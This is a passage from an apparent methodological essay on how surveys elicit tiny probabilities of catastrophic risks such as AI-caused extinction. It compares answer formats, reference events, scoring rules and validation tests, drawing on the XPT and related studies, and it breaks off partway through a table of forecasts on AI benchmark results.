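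P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The combined risk is then just over 1 in a million, 1,000 times the original figure.

If an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, there may still be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the risk, while the case where the argument is sound adds only 0.999 × 1 in a billion. The total is about 10,000 times what the argument alone implied. Careful work on the argument would barely change the estimate unless it reduced the chance of a flaw.

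A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

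Ord and colleagues discuss a safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The analysis estimated the risk at below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument, far larger than the estimated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the analysis had wrongly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected analysis put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

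The safety argument had a flaw, but fixing it didn't make the accelerator look more dangerous. Most of the disagreement about the formula is about P(X|¬A), for which there is usually very little evidence. A sensible value is the probability the respondent would have given X without hearing the argument.

A critic can object that anyone could inflate any risk this way. For example, someone could invent a theory that humanity will die out if enough people hum a certain tune, then claim the same 1 in 100,000 chance because the argument against the theory could be flawed. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection about dropping a pencil by noting that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That helps someone decide whether to drop a pencil, but a survey respondent still has to write down a probability.

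A better answer is that the probabilities people give to separate risks must add up to a plausible total. A thousand made-up theories at 1 in 100,000 each would total 1%, about 20 times Laplace's figure for extinction from all causes in a century. People can't give all of them that much, so P(X|¬A) has to be tiny unless there is some independent reason to expect a disaster. There is no such reason in the case of the tune, but there are arguments about AI that serious people accept, so a figure like 1% for AI is at least open to debate.

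The formula can also lower estimates. Someone who is 99% sure of doom, but allows a 10% chance that their argument is wrong and would say 5% if it were, should answer about 90%. Ord and colleagues add that several independent arguments are much safer than one. If two arguments for safety each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the 1 in 100,000 risk would fall to about 1 in 90 million.

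The formula can quickly test an answer such as 1 in 30 million, the public's median answer to one version of the question about AI. Respondents who give that answer but allow a 1% chance that their reasons are wrong must also believe that the risk would be below 1 in 300,000 even if those reasons were wrong. Some people will agree with that, and others will realise that they meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific number.

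### Instructions for respondents

A survey could give people the following instructions, with a separate box for each answer:

1. Write down your first estimate before reading on.
2. Think of the closest event with a known frequency. How does this event differ from it, and does the difference make it more or less likely?
3. List what would have to happen, in order. For each step, imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have already happened, and estimate the chance of the next one.
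4. Look for ways the event could happen without one of your steps, and estimate their total probability.
5. List as many ways for humanity to avoid the event as you listed for it to happen.
6. Imagine you learn that your main argument is wrong. How likely is that, and what would your estimate be then?
7. Compare your answers, decide which you trust most, and give one final estimate.

The questionnaire should not include example probabilities, because people may anchor on them. If it adds up a respondent's answers, it should also ask whether the total looks right, since the respondent may have given 1% to each route only because it seemed like a small number.

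Nobody appears to have tested these steps on extinction questions. The nearest evidence is Herzog and Hertwig's experiment with historical dates, in which assuming that the first answer was wrong helped. A survey designer can randomly give half the respondents step 3 first and the other half step 4 first. If the two groups' final estimates differ a lot, the order is affecting the answers.

It is also worth asking for a direct estimate as well as the steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes a similar project by the forecasting company Good Judgment, in which superforecasters gave forecasts on his report and separately forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. If someone's direct estimate is 2% and their steps multiply to 0.02%, the questionnaire can show them both figures and ask which one they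 believe.

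## Choosing the answer format

The answer format can affect estimates more than deliberation does. Four months of discussion in the XPT halved the AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI. When researchers changed the answer format for members of the public and showed them a few examples, the public's median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000.

### Two answers from the same people

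To compare the XPT's participants with ordinary people, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates the same extinction questions. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They answered in percentages, and their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger recalled wondering whether the team had learned anything by asking the specialists.

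The Institute then gave the same people a different questionnaire. This time they first read a list of about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the probability of each catastrophe by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

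| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in 1-in-X format | Expected deaths at the percentage | Expected deaths at the 1-in-X figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 400 million | about 530 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 160 million | about 270 |

The expected deaths assume a world population of eight billion. Over the nearly eight decades to 2100, 270 deaths is three or four a year, while lightning killed 107 Americans a year in the data that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. A government would treat AI as one of its most urgent problems if it believed the percentages, but would have no reason to assign anyone to it if it believed the other figures.

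The answer format changed the ratio between the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI and from all causes much less than it changed the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the 1-in-X format. Either format might therefore do for finding out which risks people think are larger. A cost-benefit analysis needs the absolute level of risk, which differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between the formats.

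Three things had changed between the two surveys. The answer format was different, the respondents had read the examples, and they were answering for the second time, perhaps after thinking about extinction in between. To separate the format from the examples, a researcher would need four randomly assigned groups, each answering only once:

| | Examples from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million | Examples from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100 |
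|---|---|---|
| Percentage box | Lightning appears as 0.0003% | The rarest example is dying in a car accident, 1% |
| 1-in-X format | Lightning appears as 1 in 300,000 | The rarest example is dying in a car accident, 1 in 100 |

Both groups that saw the very rare events would give low answers if the examples caused the drop, and both 1-in-X groups would if the format caused it. A fifth group with a percentage box and no examples would show how far ordinary survey answers are from the other four groups' answers.

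### What the low answers could mean

One explanation is anchoring. People who have just read 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million tend to answer in that range, whatever they believed before. The Institute looked into this by giving the public another list without the rarest events. Several people then gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger didn't say how many, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the drop in the median. Percentages aren't neutral either, since a box followed by a % sign brings to mind numbers between 1 and 99.

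Karger's team suspected that many people who state a low percentage don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and hoped that the examples would teach them. If they were right, 1 in 30 million is closer than 2% to what people had believed all along. But the new answers look too low. The public put extinction from all causes at 1 in 15 million, while the XPT's experts and superforecasters put extinction from causes outside human control alone, such as asteroids, at about 1 in 25,000. There are data on asteroid strikes, and hardly anyone in the public sample can have had a reason to think that the higher figure was 600 times too high.

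The number may also stand for a phrase. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely has to express this in the format the questionnaire offers. They may answer 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, or choose the last item when shown a list. Karger considered the possibility that people who chose the lowest number were only trying to say that they thought the risk was very low. Such an answer ranks extinction below everything else on the list but gives no probability.

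A much longer list of examples would help to tell these explanations apart. One group could see examples down to 1 in 10 million and another examples down to 1 in 10 billion. If the examples teach people to express a belief they already hold, the two groups should give similar answers. If people drift towards the examples or pick the last item, the group with the longer list should give much lower answers. Asking about something common, such as catching a cold next year, would distinguish these last two explanations. Anchoring on the examples should lower estimates for the cold too, but people who use the end of the list to mean "very unlikely" have no reason to put a cold there.

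On the present evidence, neither of the public's figures should be taken literally. The 1 in 30 million figure is doubtful because some respondents followed the bottom of the list, and the 2% figure is doubtful because the same people gave it up easily. This survey could not settle which figure is closer to the truth.

### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Answer formats differ in which probabilities near zero a person can express. The table shows how someone who believes a risk is 1 in 100,000 could answer in each format.

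| Format | Closest possible answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage text box | 0.001% | None |
| Slider in whole percentages | 0% or 1% | "Impossible", or 1,000 times too high |
| Range buttons, the lowest being "under 1%" | Under 1% | None, but someone who believes 0.9% gives the same answer |
| 1-in-X | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Whole number out of 10,000 | 0 or 1 | "Impossible", or 10 times too high |
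| Ten-centimetre logarithmic line from 1 in 10 million to certainty | A mark 2.9 centimetres from the left | About 17% for each millimetre the mark is off |
| Percentage scale with a magnified 0–1% zone | A mark inside the magnified zone | Depends on how far down the zone goes |

A percentage text box can take any answer, but people have to be comfortable with decimals to use it. If someone types 0.01 to mean 1%, the recorded answer is too low by a factor of 100, and nobody reading the data can tell. The questionnaire can catch many of these errors by showing the answer in another form ("0.01% is a 1-in-10,000 chance") and asking the respondent to confirm it.

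Anyone who enters 0 should also get a follow-up question asking whether they mean that the event cannot happen or that its chance is too small to be worth writing out. In four categories of extinction risk in the XPT, 3% to 6% of the forecasts were exactly zero. Most of these came from superforecasters, who know that zero means impossible but may have been rounding.

Percentages work for events that people know something about. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) cite a long-running American survey in which people's average stated chances of survival come very close to those in life tables, and individual answers predict who survives. Teenagers' estimates of their chances of, for example, finishing high school by age 20 also predicted whether they did. Neither kind of event is rare, and the respondents knew a lot about themselves. For extinction surveys, a percentage box suits experts and forecasters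 who use percentages in their work, and any survey whose results have to be comparable with earlier ones. With the general public, it will collect a lot of answers like 1%, 5% and 50%, which may not represent probabilities.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, offers informal evidence on how the box compares with a slider and with buttons. It describes a poll of about 570 members of the American public in four rounds, with 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely it is that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would make humanity go extinct or leave it "substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked on a range.

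The answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Both figures are far above the 2% from the XPT's public survey, but the format may not be the only reason. The poll covered disempowerment as well as extinction, had no end date and assumed that very advanced AI would be developed.

People who used buttons gave substantially lower answers than the others. Nathan Young, who ran the poll with the write-up's author, suggested that buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable. When everyone answered again after reading an argument, people with a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. AI Impacts attributed this to the difficulty of selecting the same number again if you don't remember it. Such errors matter most near zero, where being off by one point turns 1% into 2% or 0%, so there is little reason to use an ordinary slider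 for a rare catastrophe.

Buttons prevent the slips, but an analyst then has to convert each range into a number. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. For a range of 5–25%, that gives 11.2%, while the midpoint is 15%. The poll's overall median of 11% is so close to 11.2% that it may partly reflect this choice. For a range of "under 1%", the analyst must also choose a lower end. If it is 0.01%, the answer counts as 0.1%, and if it is 1 in 10 million, the answer counts as about 1 in 32,000.

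Extra answer options at the low end let people report lower probabilities, but they probably also suggest that such answers are normal. An experiment on professionals points the same way. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. These clinicians read summaries of real psychiatric cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They gave lower probabilities of harm when the scale had finer steps at the low end. Teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect.

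Neither result shows which set of buttons gives the right answer. A clinician with a vague sense that a patient is "fairly safe" may choose whatever part of the scale seems to mean "fairly safe", and that part moves when the designer changes the scale. Range buttons are a sensible choice for a public poll that needs only a rough picture of the spread of opinion. The designer should then draw up two sets, one with several ranges below 1% and one with a single range there, and randomly assign each respondent to one of them. A conclusion that holds for only one set reflects the choice of ranges.

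Some surveys offer phrases as answers instead of numbers. Liao, Wong and Fielding (2013), in *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, asked 505 students and staff at a Hong Kong university how likely they were to catch flu without a vaccination, and checked a year later who had got one. A scale of seven phrases from "almost zero" to "almost certain" predicted vaccination slightly better than a percentage scale, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.28. This result may not carry over to extinction-scale risks, because flu is common and the percentage scale had no options between 0% and 5%.

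Verbal answers can't replace numbers in estimates of extinction risk, because "almost zero" may mean 1% to one person and 1 in a billion to another. But a verbal answer can be a useful check on a numerical one. A respondent who enters 15% and then picks "almost zero" has misunderstood something, and the questionnaire can prompt them to review both answers.

### Arguments placed before the question

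AI Impacts set up the poll to test arguments, but the arguments seem to have changed people's estimates less than the answer format did. Each participant read one of eleven texts between their two estimates. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average rose by about 1.3%.

One of the eleven texts was a control. The poll introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising estimates. An appeal to expert opinion was the worst at raising them. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe about extinction, less than half the poll's median, so participants may have lowered their estimates towards it.

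In the first round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and went from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and scrappy, and many of these changes may be noise. Still, an introduction to an extinction question will probably shift the answers a little, in a direction that has little to do with how good the introduction is. The safest introduction contains only definitions.

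### Frequencies and 1-in-X chances

In a frequency question, the respondent says how many times out of 100 or 10,000 something would happen. The clinicians in the study by Slovic and colleagues gave lower figures on frequency scales than on probability scales. Yet for the same stated likelihood, they saw more risk in a patient if the figure came from a frequency scale. They also judged a patient much more dangerous when somebody else described the risk as a frequency rather than a probability. According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they had read "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues suspect that frequencies call up frightening images, because the 20 patients are easy to picture.

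This would explain the low answers too. If 20 out of 100 feels worse than 20%, a clinician would express the same amount of worry with a lower number when answering in frequencies than in percentages. The frequency format can therefore lower respondents' estimates and also make readers more alarmed by a given number, which is a good reason to publish survey results in more than one format.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of telling people their chance of dying from the disease, with 5,520 participants in the United Kingdom. It advises communicators to rely mainly on percentages and to add a figure out of 10,000 for balance, since the frequency makes the same risk seem higher. The risks tested ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, and format mostly had small effects.

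Frequency questions have two further drawbacks in a survey on extinction. If respondents must give a whole number out of 10,000, the lowest answer above zero is 0.01%, and raising the base to 10 million prompts them to think of very small risks. It is also unclear what the 10,000 refers to. There are thousands of patients or travellers to count, but only one humanity, so respondents have to imagine 10,000 worlds like this one and count those in which everyone dies. Frequency questions are better suited to the known hazards in a questionnaire.

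The 1-in-X format works well for tiny risks because it has no lower limit. But a larger X means a smaller risk, so a respondent who writes a big number to show great concern has said the opposite. Respondents can also drop a zero without noticing. The format is awkward for high probabilities too, because no whole number gives a risk between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1. Somebody who thinks extinction is 70% likely would have to write "1 in 1.4". Nearly everyone at the Harvard lecture on AI risk, where the median estimate ended up in the 60–80% range, would have found this format a nuisance.

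Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found that people reading a chance such as 1 in 200 also tend to feel that it is larger than 5 in 1,000, although the two are equal. A similar effect could lower respondents' answers somewhat, but not by a factor of 600,000.

In the most direct test of the 1-in-X format, it came last of four formats on every measure. The researchers compared it with a linear scale labelled with words, a linear scale labelled with numbers, and a percentage scale with a magnified low end, which they had designed themselves. The participants, 100 military veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students, estimated the chances of six events, ranked the events from 1 to 6, and repeated both tasks about two weeks later. The 1-in-X answers agreed least with people's own rankings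 and were the least stable over the two weeks, and people found the format the hardest to use.

Unlike that study, the XPT's public survey listed reference events beside the answer box, which may have made the format easier to handle. But part of the drop to 1 in 30 million could still come from people who didn't understand what they were filling in. Designers who want 1-in-X answers from the public should at least add commas to large numbers, show the percentage next to the answer and include a practice question, such as the chance of rolling a six.

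### Logarithmic lines and magnified scales

People can mark tiny probabilities on a logarithmic line without writing out the zeros. Many guides to health risks use such lines. Freeman and colleagues mention the Paling perspective scale, which places a new risk among familiar ones, but note that it isn't clear whether people can judge the relative sizes of risks from such a scale. For COVID-19 they recommend a linear scale that stops at a sensible maximum and is marked with descriptions of people of various ages and health conditions.

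Their advice to use linear scales is hard to apply to extinction risks. On a ten-centimetre linear scale that stops at 1%, a risk of 1 in 10 million is only a thousandth of a millimetre from the left end. That scale would also exclude the answers of AI specialists near the XPT's median of 3%. A linear scale can't show answers that may span seven orders of magnitude, so the designer has to use a logarithmic scale and accept that some people will misread it.

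Respondents are most likely to misread the line by taking its middle for an even chance. On a logarithmic line from 1 in 10 million to certainty, the middle is about 1 in 3,200. A respondent who has no idea and clicks there lowers the survey's mean, whereas the same person would raise it by answering 50% on an ordinary slider. The line therefore needs a label at every order of magnitude, a display of the chosen value in figures, and a separate "don't know" button. This format suits experts and trained forecasters better than the public.

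The magnified scale is a compromise that looks like an ordinary percentage scale, except that a drawing of a magnifying glass enlarges the stretch from 0 to 1% and spaces it logarithmically. In the designers' own test, it did about as well as the linear scales. People's rankings of the six events had a correlation of 0.72 with the rankings implied by their marks. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.55, so answers changed considerably within two weeks, whatever people had believed. Only 2% of answers were missing or incorrect, and 65% of participants found the scale easy to use.

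The magnifying-glass scale had a large effect near zero. The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the linear scale and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnified one. The median estimate for catching a cold in the next year did not change, as the designers had hoped, since the magnifying glass is meant to help only with small probabilities.

Later evidence is less clear-cut. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, randomly gave 463 undergraduates either the magnified scale or a standard one. Some students also received figures for the risks. Among those who didn't, students with the magnified scale gave lower answers for both likely and unlikely events. The magnifying glass, like the extra buttons, may draw attention to the low end and make a small answer seem expected.

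If that happens with extinction, a respondent who believes 20% might be drawn to the 0–1% zone for no good reason. The magnified scale is still probably the best single choice for a public survey, because people can use it and it lets them give very small answers. The designer chooses how low the zone goes, and a zone that stops at 1 in 100,000 will produce few answers of 1 in 30 million.

### Reference events and comparisons

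Reference events help people understand small probabilities, but the XPT's public survey suggests that people can also base their answers on them. Freeman and colleagues think it "hard, if not impossible" to choose comparisons that inform people without persuading them. In their work on COVID-19, people found comparisons with other risks in life less helpful than descriptions of who faces a higher or lower risk from the disease. Extinction has no equivalent, because everyone faces the same risk.

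A designer can still reduce the list's influence on answers. The list should run from likely events to events much rarer than any answer the designer expects, in roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale, so that no part of it looks like the natural place to answer. It should include some harmless events as well as deaths, since a list made up only of ways to die may frighten people. The designer should also give a random part of the sample a list with a different lowest event, because only a comparison between the lists shows how many respondents base their answers on the lowest event.

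Another approach is to ask for comparisons instead of numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested showing people a known risk, such as being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk being estimated is higher or lower. Perception researchers often use this method to scale judgments. Each answer can cut the remaining list of known risks in half, so four questions are enough to place a risk between two neighbours on a list of 15. If the listed risks are half an order of magnitude apart, the list covers seven orders of magnitude and the result is within a factor of about three.

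With this method, a wrong answer to the opening question permanently confines the respondent to the wrong half of the list. The opening event may also become an anchor, so its position in the list should vary at random. If the questionnaire shows the known probabilities, people may respond to the numbers, but if it hides them, an answer can be converted into a probability only if people judge the known events correctly. The participants who estimated 379 botulism deaths a year did not, since the true figure was 2.

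A reader of the Institute's post proposed a simpler format that doesn't depend on knowing about lightning. Respondents pick an order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrow it down. The same reader suggested showing people what their answers imply. Someone who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1%, and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, would be told that these answers make 80% of the biological risk natural, and could then correct either figure.

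These methods fit together fairly well in a survey of the general public. Respondents choose an order of magnitude from buttons that include "impossible" and "don't know", narrow it down, and see the result as a percentage and as a 1-in-X chance before they confirm it. A random half of the sample instead types a percentage into a plain box, which keeps the survey comparable with older ones and shows how much the format affects estimates. Nobody seems to have tried this combination on extinction questions, so a small pilot should come first.

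### Whether experts would move as far

Most figures that governments and newspapers quote come from experts, so the most important unanswered question about formats is whether experts' estimates would drop in the same way. Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement of the XPT results, expected a smaller effect because the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

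Both reasons are plausible, but Slovic and colleagues found that a finer scale lowered the answers even of clinicians who judged dangerousness professionally. Those clinicians had no figure in mind, however, because they were assessing patients they had never met. An AI safety researcher who has told colleagues "about 10%" for years will give the same figure in any format. A researcher who knows AI well but has rarely thought about extinction is more like the clinicians.

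The answer format would still matter even if it affected specialists much less than the public. The public's estimate for AI fell by 5.8 orders of magnitude. If the median of the XPT's AI specialists fell by half as many orders of magnitude, it would go from 3% to about 1 in 26,000. If it fell by a tenth as many, it would go to about 0.8%, close to twice the superforecasters' 0.38%, which would remove most of the disagreement between the two groups.

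The test should assign each expert one format at random, because someone who has just answered 3% can work out that this is 1 in 33. If estimates vary as much as guessed earlier, detecting a tenfold drop takes about 70 experts in total, and only 29 AI experts answered the XPT's question on extinction caused by AI. Surveys that reach several hundred AI researchers could run the test with almost no extra work by giving a random half of them a different answer format.

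## Testing a questionnaire before relying on it

Suppose a designer randomly assigns each half of a sample a different answer format, and one half's median estimate of extinction risk is 100 times lower than the other's. The format affects the answers, but the comparison can't show which median is closer to the truth. A format that pushed every answer down would produce the lower median even if the risk were high, so people's usual tendency to overstate rare events isn't enough reason to prefer that median.

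To learn whether a format makes people more accurate, the designer has to try it on questions with known answers, such as the odds of being killed by lightning or winning a lottery, or on forecasts whose outcomes will arrive soon. Neither closely resembles a question about extinction, so a format that does well on them may still fail there, but one that does badly on the lightning and lottery questions is unlikely to do better on extinction.

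### Known hazards

A test on a single hazard can mislead. In this invented example, people estimate three hazards in two formats:

| True chance | Answer in format A | Answer in format B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Format B's answers are always 100 times lower than format A's. A designer who tested only the rarest hazard would conclude that B is perfect and A is 100 times too high. Testing only the most common hazard would make A look perfect instead. Over all three hazards, the formats are equally wrong. In both, the answers fall by a factor of 100 from the most common hazard to the rarest, while the true chances fall by a factor of 10,000, so people using B are no better at telling rare hazards from common ones.

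The test needs hazards from across the whole range of probabilities, including something as common as a cold. The designer should check how steeply the answers rise with the true chances and how far, on average, the answers are from those chances.

Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, ran three experiments on mostly rare hazards. People gave estimates on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and the scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Some participants also saw either a risk ladder, which shows the likelihoods of other risks, or a few risks for comparison. Neither the ladder nor the comparison risks reduced the effect of the scale.

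The comparison risks reduced the worst overestimates of rare events and had less effect on estimates for more common hazards. But Persoskie and Downs found no sign that the comparisons made people's estimates agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. The comparisons may have spread the answers over a wider range without making people better judges of which hazards are more likely. If the reference events in the XPT's public survey worked the same way, the drop to 1 in 30 million is poor evidence of better judgment.

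Designers have to state the period that each test question covers, because otherwise it has no single right answer. They also need current figures, because an out-of-date one can be wrong by a factor of ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues used a figure of 107 lightning deaths a year in a population of 205 million, which is about 1 in 1.9 million per year, or 1 in 27,000 over a 70-year life. The XPT's public survey gave the lifetime chance as 1 in 300,000, mostly because far fewer Americans now die from lightning.

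A question about a lottery can test the lowest part of the range. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the UK national lottery, in which a single ticket then had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot. That is almost the same as the public's median estimate for extinction from any cause in the 1-in-X format. If respondents put the lottery at 1 in 10,000, their answers about extinction can't mean much at that level either.

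A questionnaire about extinction-scale risks also has to be tested on rare hazards. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, reports that people sometimes gave lower figures when they answered in frequencies instead of percentages. But the median estimates for the five danger levels ranged from 5% to 90%, so the study is little help in choosing a format for risks below 1%.

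Some respondents will fail a test because they don't know the hazard, and others because they can't use the format. A designer can tell them apart by including a question that shows the answer, such as a display of 10,000 dots, three of them red, with a request for the chance of picking a red one. Anyone who gets this badly wrong would have trouble reporting any small probability in that format. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had participants convert proportions below 1% between relative frequencies, decimals and displays of dots. The participants made systematic errors in seeing the dots, in giving their responses and in converting one kind of number into another.

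The Forecasting Research Institute has been running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask about low probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. He didn't say which, and he didn't know whether the result would hold up because they had forecasts from only a few hundred people. In September 2025 the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work, and it doesn't appear to have published the results since. Nobody can yet point to a format that a large experiment has shown to be accurate for tiny risks.

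Morris describes two other tests the Institute planned. One checks whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities. The other puts them in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the true probability and compare it with the forecasts. A survey can include a simple version of the first test. Karger and colleagues give the example of people who think a war in the next three years is less likely than a war in one of those years. Asking for the probability of extinction by 2050 and by 2100 can catch the same mistake. A respondent can pass this test and still give inaccurate estimates.

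### How often Dutch homeowners expect a flood

Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020), in *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, asked 1,848 people who live behind river dikes how often a flood would reach their home. Respondents either entered a number of years, with a logarithmic scale as a visual aid but no reference figure, or ticked a box marked "never". For 87% of respondents, the law required the dikes to withstand a once-in-1,250-years flood, and for the rest, a once-in-2,000-years flood.

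About 28% ticked "never", and about 10% expected a flood at least every ten years. Most of the others answered 100 years or less, and very few chose an answer between 100 years and "never", where the right answer was. Even if the other 90% had all ticked "never", the 10% would have raised the average estimate to at least 1% a year, about 12 times the legal standard of 0.08%.

The same respondents also rated the probability in words, and only about 15% of them chose zero. Almost twice as many ruled out a flood when they had to give a number of years. The study had no group that used another numerical format, so it can't show whether the logarithmic scale helped. It does show that a scale with plenty of room for small probabilities doesn't lead people to the right probability.

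People who worried about floods, or remembered high water nearby, gave higher estimates. People with better dikes did not give lower estimates, but the two dike standards differ by a factor of only about 1.6, so few residents could have noticed the difference.

The legal standard is also an imperfect benchmark because it is a design target, not a count of past floods, and the last severe coastal flood was in 1953. A few respondents lived on slightly higher ground that the water would not reach in the government's scenarios, so some who ticked "never" may have been right. Lightning and stings are better test cases because people die from them every year.

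### Scoring forecasts near zero

A designer can also score forecasts of events that have not happened yet. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, works poorly for this when the probabilities are tiny. The logarithmic score, which Karger and colleagues prefer for existential risks, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse.

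| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 1.96 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000002 | 1.9996 | −0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 1 in a million | practically 0 | 1.999996 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | minus infinity |

The Brier scores of a 1% forecast and a 1-in-a-million forecast, on a scale from 0 to 2, differ by only 0.0002 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.04 if it does. Their logarithmic scores differ by 9.2 points if the event happens. A forecaster who called an event impossible can never recover under the logarithmic score if it happens, but can under the Brier score.

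The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If the true chance is 1%, someone who says 1 in a million loses an average of 0.08 points per question compared with an accurate forecaster. If the true chance is 1 in a million, someone who says 1% loses only 0.01. Under the Brier score, both lose 0.0002.

Some people would penalise underestimates of catastrophe even more heavily, because missing a real disaster is worse than raising a false alarm. Forecasters could then improve their scores by exaggerating. Karger and colleagues would rather collect honest forecasts and let policymakers decide afterwards how cautious to be. For the same reason, a designer shouldn't pick a format because its higher estimates will get a government's attention.

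When nothing happens, the forecasts also get nearly the same logarithmic score. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated events, each with a 1% chance of happening. One says 1% every time, and the other says 1 in a million. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second person scores better under both scoring rules.

Only more questions can reduce this role for luck. The number of non-events needed to cast doubt on a rate is about three divided by that rate, which is 300 for a rate of 1% and 45 million for a rate of 1 in 15 million. Americans accumulate 45 million person-years of exposure to lightning in about seven weeks, but a tournament with 1,000 new and unrelated questions a year would need 45,000 years to reach the same number.

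Tournament organisers have mostly avoided rare events for this reason. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the IARPA tournaments used questions whose writers had put the probability between 10% and 90%, so that differences in skill would show. They were replying to Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" for its treatment of extreme events. Tetlock and colleagues say their programme was never meant for such events, but they expect its benefits to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody has tested superforecasting teams on extreme risks.

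One illustration of a superforecaster's skill shows how much harder rare events are to forecast. The forecaster raises the alarm for half of the events that happen and 16% of those that don't. If the events have a 30% chance, 57% of the alarms are correct. If they have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same skill produces about 3,200 false alarms for each correct one.

### Small forecasts about AI that came true

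The XPT offers a rare chance to check some fairly low forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Four of them were about AI systems' results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2022, participants gave these probabilities to what then happened:

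| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
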